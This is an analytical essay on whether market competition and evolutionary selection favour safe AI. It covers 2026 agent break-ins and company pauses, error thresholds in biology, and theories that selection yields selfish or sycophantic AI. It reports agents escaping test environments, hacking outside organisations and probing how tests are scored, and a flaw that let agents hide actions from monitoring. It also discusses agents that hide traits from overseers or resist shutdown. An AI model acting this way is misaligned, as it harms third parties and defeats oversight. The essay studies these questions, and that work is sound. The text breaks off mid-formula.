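Evidence in October suggested that the problem had been larger than one break-in. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported finding several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times.

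### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed. Its safety policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February, and the Semafor article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what race models predict, because the company's promise to pause now depends on how near its rivals are.

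In the same month, Anthropic gave up business on principle by refusing to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". The government, a very large buyer, thus punished Anthropic for being too restrictive. Nolan reports that Anthropic is still fighting the designation in court and has warned investors that it could lose other customers over the dispute.

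Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced another delay. The company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft and to improve its alignment. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general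 release of new frontier models.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Tech Trenches, a personal blog, gives three reasons to discount the delay: nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, the October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so current sales didn't have to wait. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) replies, in effect, that Anthropic also gives something up by moving researchers from capabilities to safety. The 100 people moved to safety are about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but they come from the teams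 that build its models.

The announcement suggests that competition limits how much care Anthropic takes. Amodei wants a law that makes every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Anthropic will try this on its own for only 14 days. If Amodei thinks 60 days is the right precaution, his company is taking less care alone than it would like everyone to take together, as in a race to the bottom. A more generous reading is that Anthropic is running a short trial before it asks others to accept a long wait.

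### Did the failures cost the companies anything?

Anthropic's accounts show no large loss of customers. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, compared with about 950 the year before. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) also reports that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But most of that year came before the July disclosures, so these figures would not show a recent loss of trust.

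The third quarter is more informative, because it began three weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That was 45% more than in the second quarter. Together with the half-year total, this increase implies that revenue had more than doubled between the first quarter and the second. Growth therefore slowed sharply just as the incidents became public.

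Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter for other reasons: customers disliked several of that period's Claude models, Fable had problems over how long Anthropic kept customers' data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI's agents had caused the best-known break-in, so if he is right, customers cared about how well the models worked for them and not much about whose computers the models had broken into.

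A developer could still lose a lot of revenue if a few customers left. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) notes that two business clients provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. A developer in that position has to worry more about those two clients' opinions than about the average user's.

OpenAI's finances are harder to judge. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, after an earlier report of more than $40 billion in mid-August. Part of that jump within seven weeks may be due to different ways of counting, and OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked about it. Bloomberg reported around the same time that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Even if these figures are too high, they aren't evidence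 that customers or investors were abandoning the company.

Investors were keen on Anthropic too. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, less than four months after disclosing that Claude had hacked three organisations. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

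When Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% at the opening of trading. The rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded caution, because the delay was in the prospectus and so wasn't entirely news. According to Tech Trenches, the index provider MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The price had also swung widely since the listing, with the company's value falling from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion. Still, investors didn't treat the six-week delay as a serious loss.

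Because of the failures, OpenAI seems to have lost mainly the time it chose to spend on repairs and whatever it would have earned from GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei likewise wrote of "costly delays" at Anthropic. These losses came from the companies' own decisions rather than from customers leaving.

### Why did they pause?

Fear of losing trust could explain the pauses even though few customers left. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors a failure to manage safety risks could harm its brand and business. A company may pause after one break-in because it expects customers to be less forgiving after a second. But each incident that customers ignore should weaken this fear.

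Legal exposure fits OpenAI's behaviour somewhat better. Its agents harmed outside organisations that had technical staff, one of which detected the intruder itself, and no customer contract capped what OpenAI might owe them. The harm was also sudden, visible and easy to trace, which may be why it led the company to stop training. Anthropic has also warned that it could be sued over harm caused by its models, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Its November delay is harder to explain this way, since Amodei says no incident prompted it.

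Employees whom developers can't easily replace also have influence. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic by November, and one former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

AI companies also compete for recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined his company because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's success and gives no figures. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could protect people whose safety doesn't affect sales of AI products, because an engineer may refuse to work for a company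 that endangers strangers even when its customers don't mind.

Amodei also presents the delay as a matter of conviction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit" and that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. The company's structure gives its founders room to act on these beliefs. They hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the law requires the company to balance profit against the public benefit. But February's change to the pause pledge shows that the founders have compromised their convictions under competition before.

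Some of the caution also serves the companies directly. Anthropic spends a great deal to make its models, so it would have reason to guard their weights from theft even if it cared nothing for the public. OpenAI could hardly continue training agents that kept escaping their test environments. The same work can protect the company, its customers and everybody else, so it is hard to say whose interests motivated it.

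### What would have happened without rivals?

It is hard to tell what competition caused, because there are no equally capable companies without close rivals to compare these companies with. A monopolist might have tested its agents more carefully because it was in no hurry. It might also have made the same mistakes and kept quiet about them, since it had no customers to lose to a rival. Competition could have caused both the haste that let the agents out and the worry about reputation that led to the pauses.

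The companies also did not act independently. OpenAI had already paused twice when Anthropic announced its delay, and a company gives up less by waiting when its main rival has just waited too. All of them were reacting to the same break-ins and political attention while their models were becoming more capable. The four companies' behavior that summer is therefore much weaker evidence than four independent trials would be.

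Incident counts are a weak measure of how careful a developer is, because a developer that looks harder finds more incidents, and one that never looks might find none. Anthropic found its three victims by searching its own records, while Google published its findings after a newspaper asked.

Independent evaluators could reduce some of this uncertainty. Amodei says they have begun working inside Anthropic. If they recorded the planned date of each training run in advance, outsiders could at least confirm that a delay had occurred.

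The timing of the disclosures also offers a partial test of how customers respond. Between August 5 and September 18, Google was the only one of the four companies that hadn't disclosed a break-in. Usage data from a marketplace such as OpenRouter, where switching is easy, could show whether customers moved to Gemini during those six weeks and away again afterwards. New models came out in the same period, so a small shift would be weak evidence, but a large one that reversed after September 18 would be hard to explain except as a response to the disclosures.

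## Does natural selection favour low error rates?

Customers, courts and employees can punish a company only for errors they notice, but natural selection doesn't depend on anyone noticing. If mistakes in copying its genome leave an organism with fewer surviving offspring, organisms that copy more accurately become more common. After billions of years of this competition, some species copy their genomes very accurately, but none does so perfectly. In some conditions, organisms that make more copying mistakes outcompete those that make fewer.

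### The longest sequence that can survive

In 1971 Manfred Eigen asked how much information a population of self-copying molecules could preserve. Suppose a "master" sequence with *L* sites, such as the letters of an RNA molecule, copies itself σ times as fast as its mutants do, and each copying gets any given site wrong with probability *u*. A copy then has no errors with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to e^(−*uL*). For every copy that a mutant makes, the master makes σe^(−*uL*) perfect copies of itself. It keeps its place only if that number is greater than 1, which means that

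*L* < ln(σ)/*u*.

With σ = 10 and *u* = 0.001, the limit, which biologists call the error threshold, is about 2,300 sites. A master with 2,000 sites makes 1.35 perfect copies of itself for each copy a mutant makes, so it survives. A master with 3,000 sites makes only 0.5, so the mutants replace it even though it copies itself ten times as fast.

Greater accuracy raises the limit much more than a greater reproductive advantage does. If σ rises tenfold to 100, the limit only doubles, to 4,600 sites, whereas a tenfold cut in *u* raises it to 23,000. The limit also doubles if half of all errors make no difference, according to a formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*.

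The threshold creates a puzzle about the origin of life, which *Hypercycle* calls Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying needs specialised machinery, probably proteins. The instructions for making a protein are long, and a molecule that copies itself inaccurately can't preserve long instructions.

The figure of 2,300 sites comes from a very simple model. Wilke (2005) explains in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* that most work on the threshold assumes that one "master" sequence is better than all the rest and that every mutant can still reproduce. Real mutations are often lethal, and dead mutants don't compete with the master. Wilke cites a mathematical proof that the threshold disappears once some mutations are lethal, though *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* reaches the opposite conclusion. He also warns against confusing the threshold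 with extinction, since the population in Eigen's model stays the same size and loses only the information in the master sequence. The link between genome length and accuracy is better supported. In computer simulations of HIV, *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* found that the highest error rate the virus could bear fell roughly in proportion to the length of its genome.

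### Why mutation rates don't fall to zero

A maximum error rate doesn't explain why organisms make any errors at all. The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant raised this question in 1937, since most mutations with any effect are harmful. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists three pressures on the mutation rate. Harmful mutations push it down. Helpful mutations push it up, and so do the time and energy needed for proofreading and repair.

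Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis also accounts for chance. In any finite population, some gene variants become more common by chance, and this random drift is stronger in small populations. As with reductions in a company's failure rate, each further improvement in accuracy brings less benefit than the last, until the benefit is so small that whether the improvement spreads depends on chance.

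Suppose a variant prevents one harmful mutation in every 100 offspring, and each of those mutations would have reduced the offspring's own reproduction by 0.1%. The variant's advantage is then one in 100,000. By the standard formula of population genetics, the variant is only about 2% more likely to take over than one with no effect in a population of 1,000, but 400 times as likely in a population of 10 million. The calculation counts the benefit for only one generation, which is roughly right for species that reproduce sexually. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that most of the mutations a variant causes are on other chromosomes, so sexual reproduction soon separates them from the variant.

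If Lynch is right, species with large populations should copy their genomes more accurately. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that mutation rates per generation are 100 to 1,000 times as high in vertebrates as in single-celled relatives with huge populations. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, found the same pattern across 14 species for errors that add or remove DNA letters.

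Bacteria also seem able to copy their DNA more accurately than they do. When researchers deleted one of the bacteria's main repair systems, some populations quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, according to *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*. Selection acts on the total error rate, so when one layer of protection works well, the others can deteriorate with little harm to the bacteria.

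Population size can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern is much less clear among mammals. *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* points out that humans have one of the highest mutation rates per generation but one of the lowest per division of the cells that produce eggs and sperm. A human generation includes many such divisions, so errors add up even when copying is very accurate.

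### Speed against accuracy

Fitzsimmons, Woods and colleagues (2018), in *A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence*, grew normal poliovirus in human cells alongside a mutant that makes about half as many copying errors. The mutant's fitness was 0.78 times that of the normal virus. The team estimates that harmful mutations reduce the normal virus's fitness by 0.137 and the mutant's by only 0.037. But the mutant copies itself more slowly, which lowers its fitness more than having fewer harmful mutations raises it.

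The researchers then selected for speed by collecting new viruses after only 4.5 hours and using them to start the next infection. In all five lineages, the accurate virus changed back to the normal form within 15 rounds. In lineages that had 24 hours per round, only some had changed back, even partly. When the researchers made this reversal harder, other mutations in the copying enzyme appeared and together raised the error rate again. The short deadline made the virus less accurate even though nothing in the experiment rewarded errors, much as a race to launch first can make a product less reliable.

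Greater accuracy can make an enzyme much slower, and losing that accuracy doesn't always make it as fast as an enzyme of another design. In a test tube, a different accurate enzyme added 4 letters per second, compared with 37 for the normal enzyme, and was about 4.5 times as selective for the right letter. In infected cells, two further mutations soon appeared that raised its speed to 17 letters per second but left it less accurate than the normal enzyme.

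Some virologists had proposed instead that RNA viruses have high error rates because mutations supply the variety a virus needs inside its host. Pfeiffer and Kirkegaard (2005), in *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice*, found that the accurate poliovirus was less dangerous to mice, which fits that view. But the accurate virus was also slower. To separate the two effects, Fitzsimmons and colleagues gave it a mutation that increased its speed without noticeably changing its accuracy, and it became almost as dangerous as the normal virus. Restoring the normal error rate with little gain in speed made it barely more dangerous. In this virus, at least, the high error rate looks like a side effect of selection for speed.

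The result can reverse, because selection favours fidelity when errors become harmful enough. For example, the drug ribavirin makes poliovirus miscopy its genome more often. At a high enough dose, a virus that copies more accurately is fitter, because it starts with fewer errors and can tolerate more of the errors the drug adds.

### How error-prone strains spread

In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain, and they have since evolved for more than 73,000 generations. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) describes how six of them became hypermutators, with much higher mutation rates than their ancestor. The cause is usually damage to a DNA repair system, which in bacteria can raise the mutation rate 50 to 100 times, according to *Adapting the engine to the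 fuel*.

The damaged repair genes probably spread by hitchhiking, which means they gave no benefit themselves but were inherited along with a helpful mutation. Suppose one cell in 1,000 has a mutation rate 100 times the normal one. Together, these cells have about a 9% chance of producing the next helpful mutation. The bacteria reproduce without sex, so if one of these cells produces the mutation and its descendants take over, they all inherit the damaged repair genes too.

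Once a population has adapted, helpful mutations become rarer and harmful ones keep arising. In three of Lenski's six hypermutator populations, the rate of new mutations later fell. In one of them, a repair gene returned to its original form and the mutation rate fell to about its starting level.

How long error-prone strains last depends on how much they need to adapt and how harmful their errors are. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* describes an experiment that exposed 20 lines of *E. coli* to rising levels of alcohol for about two years. Only eight evolved to tolerate concentrations of 7% or more, and the researchers attribute their success to high mutation rates. Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020), in *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, found that strains with up to 1,000 times the normal mutation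 rate survived in the guts of mice for over 1,000 generations alongside more accurate ones. The typical harmful mutation there seems to have reduced fitness by at most one part in 10,000 per generation. But Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, evolved strains with up to 100 times the normal mutation rate for 3,000 generations and concluded that high rates hold adaptation back.

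### Tolerating errors instead of preventing them

Selection can also make organisms better at surviving their errors. Wilke, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), using small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. They evolved each of 40 ancestors into two populations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. They then set slower-copying programs from the high-mutation populations against faster ones from the low-mutation populations. As the mutation rate in these contests rose, the slower programs began to win, because mutations did them less damage.

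When mutations are frequent, selection can favour a program that copies itself more slowly but tolerates mutations better. In an invented example, a fast program makes three copies in the time a slow one makes two, but 90% of mutations ruin the fast program and only 30% ruin the slow one. With an average of 0.1 mutations per copy, the fast program leaves 2.7 working copies and the slow one 1.9. With one mutation per copy, the fast program leaves 1.2 and the slow one 1.5. Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest", because they picture fitness as a landscape in which the slow program sits on a low, broad hill and the fast one on a high, narrow peak.

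Later simulations have mostly supported the effect. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* repeated the contests, and Wilke notes that the robust type still won in populations of only 250. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer as a population of neural networks evolved. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, however, the fragile types won every contest but one. The fragile type that lost was already close to its error threshold, which suggests that robustness is an advantage only when errors are very common. In 2005 Wilke knew of no experiment that clearly showed the effect in real viruses.

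A robust program tolerates copying errors better than a fragile one, but it doesn't make fewer of them. Similarly, a company could respond to an unreliable model by limiting the damage from each failure, for example by making every action easy to undo, without reducing the failure rate.

Error correction can also evolve. In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang simulated networks of switches that sometimes flipped at random, and let the networks with the most correct outputs reproduce. The networks regularly evolved redundant codes that recovered the right answer from scrambled switches. The redundancy also made many mutations harmless, which made it easier for better codes to evolve. However, every wrong output directly reduced a network's chance of reproducing, while real organisms and companies often aren't penalized directly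 for every error.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers can add error correction deliberately instead of waiting for it to evolve. In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a reliable machine can consist of unreliable parts. The simplest method is to do each calculation three times on separate parts and take the majority answer. If each part fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

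3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 3 in a million. Five parts bring it down to about 1 in 100 million, and seven to about 1 in 29 billion. The component that counts the votes can fail too, so a very reliable machine needs spare vote-counters as well.

Each extra pair of parts lets the machine run about 300 times as long between failures. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) explains that the number of parts therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Eigen's molecules faced a much harder problem, because the instructions for accurate copying had to survive being copied inaccurately. A computer's designers can install error correction from outside before the first copy is made.

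In the same work, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. One reason they give is that digital error correction makes copying errors negligible over such periods. Ordinary hardware is already so accurate that most computers don't use error-correcting computation, and modern codes for storing data need much less extra space than three full copies.

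Even three copies can preserve data for a very long time if somebody keeps repairing them. Suppose a file has a trillion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one in a trillion chance of flipping in a month. A single copy then gains about one error a month. With three copies and a monthly check that restores each bit to its majority value, the file would go about 28 billion years, on average, before its first uncorrected error. If nobody checked the copies for a million years, a majority vote would get about 430 bits wrong, because those bits would have flipped in at least two copies.

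These figures assume that the copies fail independently. That assumption is reasonable for stray particles and worn memory cells but not for a fire in a data centre, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose keeping copies in many distant places. Their claim about copying seems sound, since a company can keep an exact copy of a model for next year at very little cost.

### Exact copies of a flawed system

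Copying a system exactly doesn't make it act correctly. CrowdStrike's customers, for example, all received exact copies of its faulty update. Similarly, if a model misreads a refund policy, every copy will misread it too, and error correction will preserve the flaw along with the rest of the model.

Majority voting helps much less with errors of this kind. Suppose a model gets 10% of refunds wrong, and half of those errors come from requests that every copy misreads. If the other errors were independent, a vote among three copies would still be wrong 5.8% of the time, and a vote among a thousand would still be wrong on the 5% that they all misread. To do better, the company needs a different model, a test or a person who knows the policy.

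Exact copying also removes the variation that selection needs. Accurate polioviruses can change back into fast ones because some copies differ from their parents. A million identical copies of a model will not become more reliable by competing with one another, so any improvement has to come from changing the model.

### Does learning bring the errors back?

In reply to the argument from error correction, people who expect AI systems to evolve agree that a computer can easily repair a flipped bit. But they say that new code arises mainly through computation and learning, and that a system learning from its surroundings keeps changing even if it stores every bit perfectly. Selection can then act on those changes, as it acts on mutations.

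Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept much of this. They write that error correction ensures that a computer stores data and executes programs correctly, but doesn't prevent unwelcome changes that result from correct processing. An AI system has to learn new facts and methods to be useful, and if its goals aren't cleanly separated from its knowledge, learning could shift them. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a small example, since training, not a copying error, caused the harmful change.

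Variation doesn't require copying errors. Errors don't have to accumulate either, because developers can test what a system has learned before they keep it. Most mutations are random, whereas developers train systems to improve them. Eigen's threshold is also based on the assumption that nothing inspects a copy before it reproduces.

How many harmful changes build up depends on how fast they arise and how fast anyone removes them. Suppose an agent that learns on the job picks up one harmful habit every ten weeks on average. If a weekly test has a 50% chance of finding each habit, and the owner removes whatever the test finds, the agent will eventually carry an average of 0.1 harmful habits after each test. If the chance is only 1%, it will carry about ten. Habits that no test can find will accumulate as long as the agent keeps learning.

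Some people who expect AI to evolve make a stronger claim, that no controller could predict every effect of code that keeps changing. They may well be right, but the example requires only tests that find harmful changes often enough. Such tests are hardest to design for the errors that buyers also fail to notice. Whether the changes these tests miss would make AI systems more selfish or more helpful is a separate question.

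Owners can also undo harmful changes without identifying them. If one update in 10,000 does lasting harm, an agent that updates once per task has a 63% chance of at least one harmful update over 10,000 tasks. If its owner restores a tested version after every 100 tasks, the chance is 1% in each period, and the next reset removes the damage. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest such resets, supervision by copies that have changed less, and votes among copies with different experience. Votes can correct for random drift, but not for a change that the same experience causes in every copy.

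These precautions are expensive and reduce performance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that they are feasible for an institution that dominates the world and can stop others from using rival systems, so its own AI needn't be competitive. An AI company can't stop its rivals. When it resets an agent, it loses what the agent had learned about each customer's business. A rival that lets its agent keep learning may offer a more useful product, but with undiscovered errors.

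## Does selection among AI systems favour those that serve people?

An agent that learns while in use may pick up habits that its owner's tests don't detect. If one of those habits leads to more copies of the agent, the habit will become more common even if nobody wants it. For now, people make nearly all the decisions about which AI systems to copy. But software already makes a few, as when OpenRouter picks a host for a request, and developers use AI systems to help build new ones. If AI systems make more of these choices, the outcome will depend less on what people would have picked.

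### Why evolution might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, male lions that kill a rival's cubs bear them no malice, but they leave more offspring because the cubs' mother is ready to mate again sooner.

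His argument starts from the conditions for natural selection (variation, retention and unequal success), which AI systems meet easily.

He then argues that competition weakens human control. A company checks its agent's work carefully at first. After months without needing to correct anything, it stops checking to save money. Later it gives the agent vaguer goals, access to a bank account and the power to hire people. A company that refuses to do this loses business to companies that do.

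Finally, he argues that selfish variants do better once people have stopped watching. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal. An agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. If owners can't tell whether an agent is useful, one that only seems useful will spread just as well as one that is.

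The last step depends on what the extra options cost. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns a company $1,000 each time, and getting caught costs it $100,000. If the authorities catch 2% of cases, the shortcut loses $1,000 on average, and the law-abiding agent is more profitable. If they catch only 0.5%, the shortcut gains $500 on average. Hendrycks allows for this, since his less scrupulous agent breaks the law only when the fines don't exceed the profits. Courts and regulators can therefore change which agent is more profitable, at least while companies are still held responsible for what their agents do.

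### Have successful designs become less safe?

Hendrycks also claims that the most successful AI designs have had fewer and fewer safety properties. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which would easily have beaten Deep Blue, learned by playing against itself, and its decisions are much harder to explain. Large language models then developed abilities that their makers hadn't foreseen. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb.

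He is right that AI systems have become harder to inspect, but competition may not be to blame. Deep learning can do things that nobody managed to do with hand-written rules, so a developer without rivals would probably have switched to it too. The comparison also overstates how much the safety of older systems depended on people understanding them. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it would have been harmless even if nobody had understood it.

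Transparency is a means to safety, but a system can become less transparent while behaving better. In tests of agents released since 2024, newer agents broke the airline's rules far less often, and Anthropic's misalignment scores improved during 2025. But Anthropic has warned that it may become less able to measure alignment, and the agents that broke into other companies in 2026 did damage that a 2023 chatbot could not have done. If violations become ten times rarer but each does a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm still rises tenfold. The record since 2023 therefore supports a narrower claim than Hendrycks makes. Successful systems have become more opaque and capable of greater harm, but their behaviour hasn't generally become worse.

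### People as breeders

Dog breeding meets the same conditions, so it counts as natural selection in the broad sense. Yet breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI is similar. People decided what to build, release and withdraw, and they can favour docile and useful systems. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes.

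On this view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but then predicts the results of a much narrower process in which nobody is choosing. Boudry and Friederich add that companies borrow ideas from one another and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, so AI systems don't form the separate, gradually changing lineages that biologists usually study.

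But breeders can select only for traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", although Darwin's point was that nature can do much more. An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so selection wouldn't have made it selfish. For evolution to be responsible, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and stopping it.

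That reply is weaker than it looks, because selfishness could first arise by accident in training, much as mutations supply variation in nature. How far it spreads then depends on how often developers detect it. Suppose a selfish variant spreads 5% faster than its rivals in each generation, and developers delete every copy they catch. The variant dies out if they catch more than about 5% of its copies each generation. If the selfishness is so hard to detect that even careful developers catch none, the variant becomes about 130 times as common relative to its rivals after 100 generations.

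Boudry and Friederich also consider whether market competition could undo the breeders' good intentions. They point out that the competitive aviation and nuclear power industries became much safer, and they credit both regulation and passengers' demand for safe flights. The evidence on airlines suggests that passengers' demand mattered less than they claim, because passengers soon flew again after crashes. Aviation is still a good example of selection for safety, but the regulator was responsible for much of that selection.

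Both sides expect selfish, domineering AI systems to win if systems "go feral", as escaped farm animals do, by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power. Boudry and Friederich think this could gravely endanger human societies. They doubt that blind selection would last even then, because very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead. This is only partly reassuring, because those plans might not take people's interests into account.

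They also warn that a domesticated system needn't be safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

### Flattery instead of domination

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts the domestication argument but worries about the traits that domestication produces. Animals evolved to keep themselves alive, so a thirsty one looks for water. A language model that loses power stops and does nothing to get the power back. Its ancestors never had to compete for food or territory, and people select it for satisfying its users. Training speeds up this selection because it strengthens the answers people like without waiting for the market to eliminate the products they dislike. Heylighen concludes that AI systems have no reason to want to dominate anyone, and that selection makes them submissive and sycophantic.

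He thinks the danger of a submissive system is that it confirms whatever its user already believes. He cites reports of people who became paranoid or psychotic, or took their own lives, after chatbots encouraged their thinking. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o fits this account well, since users preferred it in the trial before its release.

But an AI system can do harm without seeking power. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they seemed to be trying to find out how their test was scored, which is the sort of subordinate goal that Heylighen allows AI systems to have. Pursuing it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. Heylighen's account also fits chatbots better than agents that keep learning, because it relies partly on the fact that an ordinary language model doesn't change after training. Selection for usefulness may well prevent a drive to dominate, but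 it makes systems useful to their users and doesn't protect anyone else.

### Serving people as insurance

Benefits to the public pose a problem for any theory that evolution will favour helpful AI. Suppose one lineage, a group of systems descended from the same model, spends part of its resources on public health. People become healthier and richer, and can afford more AI of every kind. Only the helpful lineage gave up resources, but its rivals share the benefit, so it falls behind.

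*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a solution to this problem. Copies of a model share weights, data centres and power supplies, so they can all fail together. The model's lineage then needs people to restore it. If people first restore the copies that have helped them, serving people works like insurance. It puts the lineage at a disadvantage in normal times but helps it recover after a disaster.

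An example with invented numbers illustrates this. A "self-directed" copy puts all its resources into spreading, while an "aligned" copy spends a fifth of its resources on serving people. In the 90% of generations when nothing goes wrong, each self-directed copy leaves 2 successors and each aligned copy leaves 1.6. In the other 10%, a shared failure strikes. People restore the aligned copies, which leave 1 successor each, but ignore nearly all the self-directed ones, which leave 0.01 each on average. The table shows how many copies each lineage has per original copy after nine normal generations and one failure.

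| Aligned share of the lineage | Before the failure | People restore those that helped | People restore every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 5 | 512 |
| 49% | 202 | 100 | 202 |
| All | 69 | 69 | 69 |

Self-directed copies leave more successors on average, 1.8 per generation compared with 1.54. But growth compounds, so one generation in which 99% of the copies disappear cancels most of the gains from the other nine. If *f* is the aligned share, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

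0.9 ln(2 − 0.4*f*) + 0.1 ln(0.01 + 0.99*f*),

which is highest when *f* is about 0.49. A lineage with that mixture grows by 59% per generation over the long run, compared with 53% if every copy is aligned and 18% if none are. A lineage does best with a mixture for the same reason that an investor may hold both shares and bonds.

The last column of the table shows what happens if people restore aligned and selfish copies equally. Serving people then has the same drawback but brings no extra benefit, so the best share of aligned copies is zero. This holds however much the lineage depends on people, because its selfish copies get the same help.

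A mixture also requires copies that act independently, but copies of one model often act alike. If all the copies in a lineage did the same thing in each generation, selection would favour either full alignment or none. In the invented case it would favour full alignment, because 53% growth is faster than 18%. In general, though, Lo and Zhao find that alignment is harder to sustain when the copies act together.

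### When the insurance stops paying

Selection favours alignment in this model only if people can tell which systems helped them. Suppose people restore aligned copies with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*, and the lineage can't restore itself. With the same costs and 10% risk of failure, *s* has to exceed 74% for any alignment to survive. If *s* is lower, too many self-directed copies are restored without bearing the cost of alignment.

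The lineage must also go on needing people. If people always identify the right copies, the best aligned share is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*a*,

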